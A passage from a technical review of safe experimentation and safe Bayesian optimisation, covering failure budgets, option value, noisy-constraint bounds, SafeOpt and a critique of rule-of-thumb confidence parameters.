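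The search makes the simulator's errors worse. Suppose 100 settings are equally good, but the simulator's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The setting with the highest estimate will appear about 2.5 points better than it is, because the search selects the largest overestimate. Similarly, if many risky settings look attractive, the search tends to select those whose danger the simulator underestimates.

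An experimenter should therefore treat the best simulated setting as a candidate for cautious testing. A simulator can still be useful even if its optimum is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues suggest using one to estimate how quickly the real readings are likely to change between settings, which helps in choosing the length scale of a Gaussian process.

### Widening the tested range in stages

Engineers can start testing at lower energy, lower speed or a lighter load, and increase these as the results allow. Kirschner and colleagues first tuned the proton accelerator at a beam current of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of its normal level. Losses were lower at that current, so a poor setting could raise them further before they reached a limit. They later raised the current to about 1,930 microamperes.

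They also limited two of the four safe versions of their method to steps of 10% of each control's range, and in the low-current test kept the predicted readings 10% below the limit. Small steps saved time at low current. Without the step limit, one version took about one and a half times as long, because the machine needed longer to settle after each large change.

An algorithm that passes one stage of testing may still fail the next. CMA-ES, a general-purpose search algorithm, completed the low-current test without tripping the interlock but tripped it after 50 steps at full current. One of the team's own safe methods also tripped it, after 110 steps. The full-current test used more controls and an earlier configuration with no safety margin, so the higher current may not be the only reason for the trips. Another of the safe methods completed the full-current test twice without a trip.

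Staging works best when danger increases gradually and the experimenter measures it at every stage. It gives much less protection against a sudden change, as in the example reactor, which settles with coolant at 40 °C and runs away at 41 °C. Smaller steps reduce the risk of jumping far past a limit, but halving the step doubles the number of tests needed to cover the same range. If the part suffers fatigue, the extra tests also use up some of its life.

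### Asking someone who knows

An expert can sometimes identify a dangerous action without anyone trying it. But an expert who has to approve every trial becomes a bottleneck, so it matters whether an automated learner can eventually proceed without approval.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) present a mathematical model of a learner that faces a series of situations. In each one, the learner either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate.

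The learner can reuse the mentor's advice in similar situations. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Advice from one situation, x′, can be wrong for a nearby situation, x, but the closer the two situations are, the less harm it can do. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

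#### Why the learner may have to keep asking

Even with this assumption, in some problems a learner must keep asking questions at a steady rate to avoid near-certain catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as T increases, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof constructs a problem in which the possible situations are divided into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Advice about which action is safe in one section does not help in any other. If there are many more sections than questions the learner can ask, it has to guess in most of them, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make the total risk overwhelming.

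For example, with a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections, L = 1 and situations spread evenly from 0 to 1, the learner has no advice for at least 97% of the sections, so it guesses wrong about 483,000 times. Local generalisation keeps the average risk of catastrophe from each wrong guess down to 1 in 120,000, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is still only about e⁻⁴, or 2%.

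The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions, or the learner could ask about every section. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because if there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so harmless that the learner would have a reasonable chance of survival.

This result means that local generalisation alone cannot justify removing the supervisor. It is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that every learner on every machine needs permanent supervision.

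#### When the need to ask fades

The learner can ask less and less often if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, the family of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has a VC dimension of 1. At any single distance, a large enough c means braking and a small enough c means not braking. But no value of c means braking at the longer of two distances and not at the shorter.

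A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary can choose every situation, Plaut and colleagues instead require a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that don't match the mentor's choices. It occasionally queries the mentor at random, and also does so whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the proposed action.

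The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the risk of each. The algorithm makes relatively few mistakes because the family is learnable. Each mistake carries little risk because the algorithm asks in unfamiliar situations, so its mistakes happen close to known cases. The total risk is at most the number of mistakes times the greatest risk of any one, and this product shrinks towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which the algorithm asks also falls, since each answer about an unfamiliar situation makes the area around it familiar.

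#### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to learners that must also perform well when an early action can permanently determine which states they can reach later. The learner gets no resets and still asks the mentor for help a shrinking share of the time, and its average performance approaches the mentor's.

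The proof has three steps:

1. It starts with a method that receives the mentor's answer in every round and shows that the method still works if it receives only a random sample of the answers.
2. It adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which keeps the total risk of catastrophe small.
3. It shows that any method with this guarantee also performs well.

For the third step, Plaut and colleagues split the learner's shortfall into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner does reach. The safety guarantee covers many possible definitions of catastrophe at once, including "moving into states that the mentor would probably have avoided", so it limits the first kind of loss as well as the second. If the total safety shortfall is r, the total performance shortfall over T rounds is at most (T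 + 1)r, or roughly r per round.

The share of rounds in which the algorithm needs to ask a question can fall very slowly. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm would need to ask in about 3% of a million rounds if n is 1, but in 53% if n is 10. It also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody yet knows how to do in general.

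For engineering optimisation, the choice of mentor is an even greater limitation. The learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor, but not to find a better setting than those the mentor already knows. On a new machine, the best settings may be in a range where no one has experience. Experts can also be confidently wrong, as the G650's test engineers were about the stall angle. Asking a mentor is therefore more useful for ruling out known dangers than for judging a setting that is new to everyone.

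### The risk that remains

Suppose a search proposes a damaging setting in one trial out of 50, and the interlock fails to prevent the damage one time in 100. Damage then occurs in one trial out of 5,000, so a series of 500 trials has about a 10% chance of causing damage at least once. Without the interlock, damage would be almost certain. If the interlock also stops 5% of the harmless trials, the experimenter loses about 25 of them. A lower trip level may reduce the chance of damage but will usually cause more false stops.

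A second protective measure can reduce the risk further if it fails for different reasons from the first. An interlock and a backup controller that use the same faulty sensor, or the same wrong damage limit, can fail together. Protection therefore makes irrecoverable violations rarer but does not rule them out, so the experimenter still has to decide how much remaining risk to accept during the search.

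## Unsafe evaluations as a limited budget

Even good protection lets an occasional damaging trial through, so the experimenter needs a rule for how many the search may contain. The usual treatment of feasibility constraints gives every failed trial a bad score so that the optimiser learns to avoid failures. This is enough when a failure wastes one trial, but the score leaves out most of the loss when a failure destroys equipment.

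### What a penalty leaves out

When a test unit breaks, the experimenter loses every trial still planned for it. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a simple version of this situation, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines and must stop when the money runs out. Standard strategies have performance guarantees that assume a fixed number of rounds. Here the number depends on the gambler's choices, so those guarantees do not automatically apply.

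A failure may also leave no measurement. Stenger and colleagues describe the simple remedy of recording a fixed penalty whenever a trial crashes. But a Gaussian process models scores as changing smoothly between neighbouring settings, and choosing scores that join up at the edge of the crash region can take a lot of expert knowledge. Suppose a weight of 20,000 lb on a drill bit scores 1 point above average, 40,000 lb breaks the bit, and the model's length scale is 10,000 lb. Recording the breakage as −1 gives a predicted score of 0, exactly average, at 30,000 lb. Recording it as −10 lowers that prediction to −4.8, and the optimiser will avoid a weight that might be excellent.

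Stenger and colleagues also list remedies that don't require an arbitrary number. The experimenter can train a separate model to predict which settings will crash, or replace the missing result with a pessimistic prediction from the existing model. Both methods help the search avoid crashes, but neither accounts for the lost equipment.

Penalties also let later gains make up for a failure, which is acceptable when the football robots break replaceable gears but not when a failure destroys the only prototype. A single penalty value does not suit every unit in a stock of equipment either, because breaking the last one ends the search.

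### Three forms of budget

A budget limits the total harm over the whole search instead of scoring each trial separately. It can take three forms.

| Form | Rule | Losses it suits | What the experimenter has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | At most B unsafe trials | Similar units, replaceable from stock | Whether each trial failed |
| Zero | No unsafe trials | Injury, or the only prototype | Enough to predict safety beforehand |
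| Price or cap on total size | Each violation costs more the further it goes | Wear and overheating, which grow with the violation | How far each violation went |

The hard count is the failure budget B from the formal problem. The case B = 0 has its own row because everything the experimenter knows about the danger must then come from safe trials and prior knowledge. A larger budget, such as B = 3, lets the experimenter learn from a failure as well.

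The third form comes from Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, who tuned a simulated cooling system of the kind found in air conditioners. Its compressor can tolerate gas that is slightly too hot for a short time, but a large overshoot risks lasting damage. The rule, with the safety function s and threshold h, is

c(v₁) + c(v₂) + … + c(v_T) ≤ C, where v = max(h − s(x), 0).

Here v is the size of a violation, C is the cap, and c is a cost function that the engineer chooses. This function must be zero when there is no violation and never decrease as the violation grows. If a machine has several constraints, each has its own cap.

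Suppose the cost is the square of the overshoot in degrees and the cap is 100. The budget then allows one overshoot of 10 °C, four of 5 °C or a hundred of 1 °C. Xu and colleagues also limit the share of the remaining budget that one trial may use. If that share is a quarter, the first trial may use at most 25, an overshoot of 5 °C. If it uses all 25, 75 remains, and the next trial may overshoot by at most 4.3 °C. The algorithm can enforce these limits only with high probability, because it has to predict the overshoot before each trial.

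The other forms are special cases. With C = 0, no violation is allowed, and with an unlimited C, violations during the search do not matter. If every violation counts as 1, whatever its size, C limits the number of violations.

A penalty uses the same cost function as a cap, but subtracts the cost from the objective instead of limiting the total. It suits losses that money can make up for. A cap suits damage that builds up towards a limit, as with ITER's allowance for plasma disruptions. Neither works well for crashes, because the experimenter can count them but not measure them.

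One experiment may need several budgets. A team tuning a drone's controller might allow no collisions with people, two crashes that destroy a drone, and a capped amount of motor overheating.

### Where the number comes from

Uchida and colleagues suggest preparing several robots of the same type and using the number of robots as the upper limit on unsafe trials. That is how many failures can physically happen, but a team with n robots can continue after at most n − 1 failures, because the nth destroys the last robot. In the notation used here, where failure B + 1 ends the run, four robots give B = 3.

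Published definitions differ on whether a search can continue after it has used up its budget of failures. In the 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues, it cannot. In the method of Marco and colleagues, it can, but only with settings that have a high estimated probability of being safe. A search with a budget of three can therefore continue after its third failure under the second definition but not the first, which matters when comparing results.

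Other constraints, such as the schedule, often allow fewer failures than the stock does. Suppose a laboratory has five robots and six weeks, the tests need four weeks, and fitting and calibrating a replacement takes one week. The schedule then allows two failures, although the stock would allow four. A promise to deliver three working robots at the end would also limit the laboratory to two failures.

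An interlock can raise the number of allowable violations again, because most violations then do no damage. The laboratory can allow more violations than it has robots, provided it has good evidence of how often the interlock works.

### How far a budget stretches

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that T trials cause at most B failures is

Σ (T choose k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)^(T−k), summed over k from 0 to B.

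"T choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k trials fail. For B = 0, the sum is (1 − p)^T. With a 1% risk per trial, 100 trials have a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of causing no failure.

| Failures allowed, B | Chance that 100 trials stay within B at 1% risk each | Highest risk per trial for a 95% chance of staying within B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 74% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.82% |
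| 3 | 98% | 1.4% |

Allowing one failure instead of none makes the largest proportional difference, letting the experimenter take about seven times as much risk per trial. Allowing three raises the tolerable risk roughly 27-fold. Xu and colleagues' guarantee follows the same pattern as the first row. For a 95% chance of staying within the cap over 100 trials, each trial may have at most about a 0.05% chance of exceeding its share.

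It is also very hard to show that a risk is as low as 0.05%. By the 3/n rule, this would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 220 for a risk of 1.4%. A budget of zero unsafe evaluations therefore usually depends on a model or a wide safety margin.

A budget that is enough for a short search can be too small for a long one. If each trial has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a budget of B = 3 unsafe evaluations is almost certain to last for 100 trials but has only a 26% chance of lasting for 500.

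The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team has the wrong safety threshold, in which case each trial has a 10% risk of failure, and that the trials are safe otherwise. The average risk is still 1% per trial. But the chance of no failures in 100 trials is now about 90%, and three spares barely improve the odds, because about ten trials will fail if the threshold is wrong. Although spares protect against bad luck, they help with a shared mistake only if the team stops after the first failure and looks for the cause.

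### What a spare is worth

The experimenter can calculate the value of a spare unit. Suppose ten trials remain on a test rig and a known setting earns 1 point per trial. An untried setting has a 40% chance of being good and earning 2 points per trial. Otherwise it earns nothing and breaks any rig it is tried on.

With one rig, the known setting earns 10 points. Trying the new one is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average, so the experimenter should leave it alone. With two rigs, a failure costs one rig and one trial, and the other nine trials can go ahead on the second rig with the known setting. Trying the new setting is then worth

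0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 9 = 13.4 points.

The spare rig adds 3.4 points, raising the best available result from 10 to 13.4, because it lowers the chance of being good that the untried setting needs to be worth trying from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11. A third rig would add nothing, because one failure already settles whether the setting is good.

The spare's value also depends on how many trials remain:

| Trials remaining | Best result with one rig | Best result with two rigs | Value of the spare |
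|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 139.4 | 39.4 |

Even a good result on the last trial comes too late to use again, so a risky trial is most valuable at the beginning, when the experimenter has the most time left to use what it reveals.

The example also shows why no fixed penalty can be right. If the first of the ten trials breaks the only rig, the nine points that rig would still have earned are lost, so the correct penalty is 9. If there are two rigs, the surviving one earns those nine points, so the correct penalty for the same setting and the same accident is 0.

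### Irreversible choices and option value

Economists have studied this problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, justify restricting a project. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of their argument. An owner can develop a piece of land in either of two periods but can never restore it. The owner will know which use is better by the second period, so preserving the land in the first keeps both choices open until then.

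If a and b are the later payoffs of the two choices, the value of keeping both open is

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the best result of choosing beforehand. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since it compares plain averages. In the environmental literature it has the name "quasi-option value", and Fisher proves that it equals the value that investment theorists place on being able to postpone a purchase.

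The rig example fits this formula if a simulation can show whether the new setting is good and its result arrives after one trial. The experimenter runs the known setting once, then chooses a setting for the remaining nine trials. Over those nine, the known setting would earn 9 points and the new one either 18 or 0. Choosing after the result earns 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 9 = 12.6 points on average, while choosing before it earns at most 9, so waiting adds 3.6. With the point from the first trial, the average total is 13.6, compared with 10 for deciding at once.

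Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. They wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 reply to a critic, *Quasi-Option Value*). In the example, if the new setting were more than 91% likely to be good, the experimenter should try it immediately, even on the only rig, because the output lost by waiting would outweigh anything the simulation could save.

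The 1974 argument assumes that information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land, but often the experimenter can learn only by running the trial. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, a company can confirm that there is oil under the seabed only by drilling exploratory wells. The important question is then how much development is necessary, because a few wells do far less harm than a whole oilfield.

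Spare equipment makes the same kind of partial commitment possible. An experimenter with two rigs can learn about the new setting by risking one of them, rather than the only one. The spare is worth 3.4 points and the simulation 3.6, so they are nearly interchangeable in this case. Fisher and Hanemann believe that in most environmental disputes people can get the information through separate research. Engineers should likewise check whether a simulation or a test on a cheap sample could answer the question before they risk a rig.

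Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extend the argument to several periods and apply it to polluted lakes. A lake may never recover if pollution continues past some unknown point, so here the option value favours acting early. An experimenter faces the same situation when test units deteriorate in storage or a patient's condition worsens. The argument favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, which may not be the cautious one.

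Option value is not necessarily large. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if no further information will come. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to wait a year and learn more accounted for over 75% of what people would pay. A better estimate of the risk can matter as much as a larger budget. In the rig example, raising the estimated chance of a good setting from 40% to 60% increases the value of trying it on a single rig by 4 points, slightly more than either the spare or the simulation is worth.

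### What noisy readings rule out

A cap on the total size of violations depends on measuring them, and sensors make errors. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, proved how much these errors cost. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses an action and receives a noisy reading of how far that action overspends an allowance. A negative value means a saving. The total depends on whether savings count:

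| Measure | What it adds up | Total for −1, +1, −1, +1, … over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal violation | The final balance, if overspent | 0 |
| Budget violation | The largest overspend over any unbroken run of rounds | 1 |
| Hard violation | Every overspend, with no credit for savings | 50 |

Budget violation is a suitable measure for a battery that later savings can recharge, because its value equals the capacity the battery needs. Hard violation is the right measure for lasting damage, such as from overheating, because gentler trials afterwards do not repair it.

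Suppose a method promises, for every problem of this kind, an average regret of at most R and an average budget violation of at most V. If σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise and V is no more than T/2, Aggarwal proves that

R ≥ (T/4)·exp(−4V²/σ²T).

Regret here is the total output lost compared with the best fixed action that respects the allowance in every round. For 10,000 rounds, each with an output between 0 and 1, and with σ = 1, the bound gives:

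| Promised limit on budget violation, V | Regret that the method must accept in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 25 | At least 1,947 |
| 50 | At least 920 |
| 100 | At least 46 |
| 200 | Practically no lower limit |

The proof compares two machines. On the first, full output always stays within the allowance, while on the second, any output slightly exceeds it. For V = 50, readings from the two machines differ by 0.01 on average, but each reading has a typical error of 1. Even the average of all 10,000 readings has a typical error of 0.01, as large as the difference, so a learner cannot reliably tell which machine it has. If it holds back, it will waste output on the first machine, and if it runs at full output, it will exceed the allowance on the second.

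The result shows that no method can keep both regret and budget violation to the order of √T on every such problem. If regret grows no faster than √T, violation must grow at least as fast as σ√(T log T). If violation grows no faster than √T, regret grows in proportion to T, so the method loses a fixed share of the output however long it runs. Aggarwal also gives an algorithm that achieves √T regret with a budget violation of order √(T log T), so the limit is exact apart from constant factors. The extra logarithm increases the violation only modestly, so controlling a budget that savings can refill remains practical.

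The outlook is much worse for hard violation. If σ is at least 1 and the learner does not know the noise distribution, either regret or hard violation must reach at least T/6 in the worst case, which is about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds. This is because a steady limit measured by a noisy sensor can produce exactly the same readings as a fluctuating limit measured by a perfect sensor. Running close to the average limit is harmless in the first case but causes frequent violations in the second. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian, and how large it is, helps only a little.

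These are worst-case results about long runs, so a particular machine may be much easier. They also do not limit the number of broken rigs, since a break can be noticed without an accurate sensor. Aggarwal mentions that earlier methods have avoided the bounds by using exact readings of the constraint or an action known to be safe with some margin. In the two-machine problem, zero output is safe on both machines, but it has no margin on the second, so knowing that it is safe does not help. When readings are noisy, an experimenter should therefore choose a safe seed well inside the limit.

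### Whether a budget invites failures

A manager might object that a team allowed to break three robots will break all three. The rig example partly supports this. The best plan with one rig breaks none, while the best plan with two breaks 0.6 on average, which the experimenter accepts because the average result improves by 3.4 points.

The calculation assigns no value to a rig after the ten trials. If a surviving rig is worth w points to someone else, trying the new setting is worthwhile only if 0.6w is less than 3.4, which means w must be below about 5.7. A count alone does not account for this because it puts no penalty on failures up to B. Combining two of the forms fixes this, with the count as a ceiling and a penalty for each failure within it.

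Marco and colleagues' method deliberately uses its budget of failures. It gradually accepts riskier settings while failures remain in the budget and none has happened recently, and it becomes more cautious after a failure. In their simulated tests, it still used up its budget more slowly than two methods that ignored how many failures were left. Taking the remaining budget into account can therefore reduce the number of failures, at least compared with letting an algorithm fail freely until someone stops it.

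Using up the budget of unsafe evaluations does not guarantee a good result. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) tests a cautious search method on artificial problems in which every control is an on-off switch. The cautious method improved more slowly at first but later found the best safe setting. On several of the problems, the comparison methods reached the limit on unsafe evaluations instead.

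The incentive to use up the failure budget depends largely on how the team scores the search. If only the best setting found counts, unused failures have no value at the end, so the final trials are a good time to gamble. In the rig example, repeating the known setting on the last trial would reveal nothing, while the new one has a 40% chance of being twice as good. If the output of every trial counts, the new setting has an expected score of 0.8 points and the known setting a certain 1, so the experimenter should stay with the known setting. Kim and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that the real consequences of a violation should guide how much performance to give up for fewer failures, and a score that includes these consequences removes most of the reason to gamble at the end.

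A budget of zero gives the team a reason to decide that a doubtful trial was not a violation, because one admitted violation ends the search. A positive budget makes it easier to report violations honestly, but it limits them only if it stays fixed. A budget of three broken robots, for example, has no effect if the manager buys three more whenever the first three break.

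## Searching when no unsafe evaluation is allowed

When no failures are allowed, the experimenter has to infer from earlier safe trials which new settings are safe. The best-known method for this is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues tested on recordings from injured rats. Many later methods keep SafeOpt's structure but change the test for whether a setting is safe.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

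In its original form, SafeOpt treats one measured quantity as both the objective and the safety function, so a setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The experimenter divides the range of each control into a finite list of settings and supplies at least one safe seed. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and calculate a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every setting. New results can narrow these bounds but never widen them.
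2. Use the lower bounds to work out the safe set.
3. Mark the likely maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so they could still turn out to be the best.
4. Mark the likely expanders, the safe settings where a good result could add a new setting to the safe set.
5. Try the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

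The search can stop once the gap is small at every marked setting.

Suppose a control runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the threshold h is 0.5, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and the safe set contains four settings.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Could be the best? | Could extend the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
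| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | No | Yes |

SafeOpt tries 0.5, which has the widest gap. This setting can't be the best, because its upper bound is below the lower bound at 0.4, but trying it can show whether the algorithm may go further. If the trial raises the lower bound at 0.5 to 0.72, the setting 0.6 joins the safe set, since 0.72 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.52.

### Two tests for safety

The original algorithm builds the safe set with the Lipschitz test, l(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h. If l = 0.9, h = 0.5 and L = 2, every setting within (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 of the tested one is safe.

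The steps get shorter as the search approaches the limit. In an example with exact readings, the safety function starts at 0.9 and falls by 1 for each unit the control moves, so the true limit is at 0.4. The first trial, at 0, shows that settings up to 0.2 are safe. A trial at 0.2 extends this to 0.3, the next to 0.35 and the one after to 0.375. With L = 1, the true rate of change, the first trial would have shown that settings up to 0.4 are safe. Overestimating L therefore adds trials even when it doesn't stop the search.

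Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, removed L because it was one more number to choose. They read safety directly from the Gaussian process:

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

With h = 0.5 and β = 2, a setting with a prediction of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2 passes, because its lower bound is 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is above h. A setting with a prediction of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4 fails, because its lower bound is 0.4. If trials nearby reduced that uncertainty to 0.3, the lower bound would rise to 0.6 and the second setting would pass too.

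To find expanders without L, the algorithm refits the model as if a trial had returned its upper bound, then counts the new settings that would pass. The Gaussian process still contains an assumption about how fast the function changes, mainly in its length scale.

A year later, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* extended the method to several safety functions separate from the objective. For example, a robot controller that reacts strongly may follow its target closely on average but still overshoot it. A setting must now pass the test for every safety function. The method can also reuse results from one operating condition in another, such as a different flying speed.

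### What the guarantee covers

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the experimenter chooses δ, no trial in the whole run is unsafe. It also guarantees, with the same probability, that the search eventually finds a setting within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one reachable from the seeds.

The set of reachable settings starts with the seeds. Each step adds every setting that would pass the Lipschitz test if the experimenter knew the true values at the settings already in the set to within ε, and the steps repeat until no more settings can be added. A setting outside the final set may be safe, but the search is not guaranteed to find it.

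"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. In a version of the proof by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, the search needs at most about

8β²γ(N + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/η²))

trials. N is the number of reachable settings, η is a noise setting in the Gaussian process, and γ is the information gain, the most that the trials could reveal about the function. With N = 1,000, β = 2, γ = 5 and both η and ε equal to 0.1, the limit is about 3.5 million trials. Real searches stop after tens or hundreds, so in practice the second part of the guarantee promises them very little. They often find good settings anyway, because most functions are easier than the worst case.

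### Safe settings beyond a gap

Suppose a motor runs smoothly at 30 revolutions per second, shakes itself apart between 40 and 50, and runs smoothly again above that. Its best speed is 60. If the only safe seed is 30, SafeOpt will increase the speed towards 40 and stop. It can't try 60, because nothing it has measured shows that 60 is safe, and it can't measure the unsafe speeds in between.

The simplest remedy is a second seed on the far side of the unsafe region, if one is known. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) instead proposed trying settings outside the safe set with a backup controller ready to take over. This allows a search for the best setting overall, provided the backup can act in time.

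Results from similar equipment can also reveal safe regions that a search from the seed does not reach. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this on simulated mobile phone networks. They adjusted an antenna's tilt or beam width, and the safety constraint was that enough users kept an acceptable signal. Before searching, the algorithm borrowed ten data points from the most similar antenna and gave them less weight than real measurements. It judged similarity from a different control, using beam width to find a similar antenna when adjusting tilt. In one run, the borrowed points gave the algorithm access to three separate safe regions.

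Castell Blasco and Bouton ran the comparison on 15 simulated networks with ten starting points each. When tuning tilt, their method reached the best values about seven trials earlier than the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt. That would save a week on a live network, where one trial can take a day. For beam width, the two methods performed almost equally well. Borrowing from the least similar antenna did not help, but it did not slow the search either.

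These results concern speed. Safety is the harder problem because, when borrowed data help decide which settings are safe, a poor match can make a dangerous setting look harmless. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest, as future work, requiring a minimum similarity before borrowing data.

### A quadrotor tuned in 30 trials

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial four-rotor drone. They tuned two numbers that set how strongly the drone responds to its position error and its speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. Deviations from the target and control effort lowered its score.

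The team divided the range of the two numbers into 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. It set the safety threshold slightly below the score of a poor but stable starting controller, because a threshold equal to that score would have left no margin for any neighbouring combination to pass the test. It set β, the degree of caution, to 2.

Over 30 trials, the algorithm never chose a combination that scored below the threshold. The first three trials were close to the starting point. Later trials spread out to extend the safe set, then increasingly clustered around the best combination. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started in the far corner of the range, where the model was most uncertain and the controller was unstable.

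The result shows that the method can work on hardware with very few trials, but 30 trials without a violation are too few to show that the risk is low. The threshold also applied to a proxy for stability, not a direct measure of danger to the drone.

Other groups have since used SafeOpt and its variants on drives, pendulums and legged robots. According to Stenger and colleagues, one team they reviewed reported safety violations and traced them to wrong Gaussian process settings. Many teams fix these settings before the search, but it isn't always clear how to choose them for a function nobody has measured.

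### Why a fixed β voids the guarantee

The 2025 paper in which Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe criticised rule-of-thumb values of β summarises a longer study. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains what goes wrong with such values and measures how often.

SafeOpt's proof requires the bounds to hold at every setting and in every round together. A range of two standard deviations either side of a prediction (β = 2) is a 95% interval for only one setting at one time. Under the model, a setting that only just passes the test with β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and thirty independent trials of such settings would have a 50% chance of including at least one violation. SafeOpt does not try only borderline settings, but it tends to choose uncertain ones, which usually lie at the edge of the safe set.

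A second difficulty is that the probabilities in a Gaussian process are averages over all the functions that fit the model's assumptions, while the experimenter has one machine with one fixed function. If that function is unusual, the bounds can fail far more often than they do on average.

A valid β has to allow for this. One commonly used formula is

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the size of the measurement noise and γ is again the information gain. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of how large and how uneven the function is compared with what the model expects.

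With B = 10, R = 0.1 and γ = 5, a 5% chance of failure requires β = 10.4, and a 0.1% chance requires β = 10.5. Making the risk fifty times lower barely changes β because nearly all of it comes from B, which nobody knows how to derive for a real machine. The usual choices of 2, 3 or 4 for β are far too small for a function with B = 10.

#### How often the search became unsafe

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions of a single control, each with a norm of 10. They first checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed for 27% of the data sets, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

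They then ran 10,000 complete searches per function, each with two safe seeds and fresh measurement noise. The first four rows of the table show versions of SafeOpt, and the last shows LoSBO, an alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Version | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
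| Valid formula, B too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B correct (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, B too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Although the average for β = 2 is about 4%, more than a quarter of the runs on one function were unsafe. An experimenter cannot know beforehand whether a machine resembles that function or one of the harmless ones.

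The table also helps explain why people keep using β = 2. With the correct B there were no violations in a million runs, although the chosen δ would have allowed up to 1%. But nearly a third of the runs could not start, because the bounds around the seeds were too wide for any search. Doubling B as a precaution prevented two-thirds of the runs from starting.

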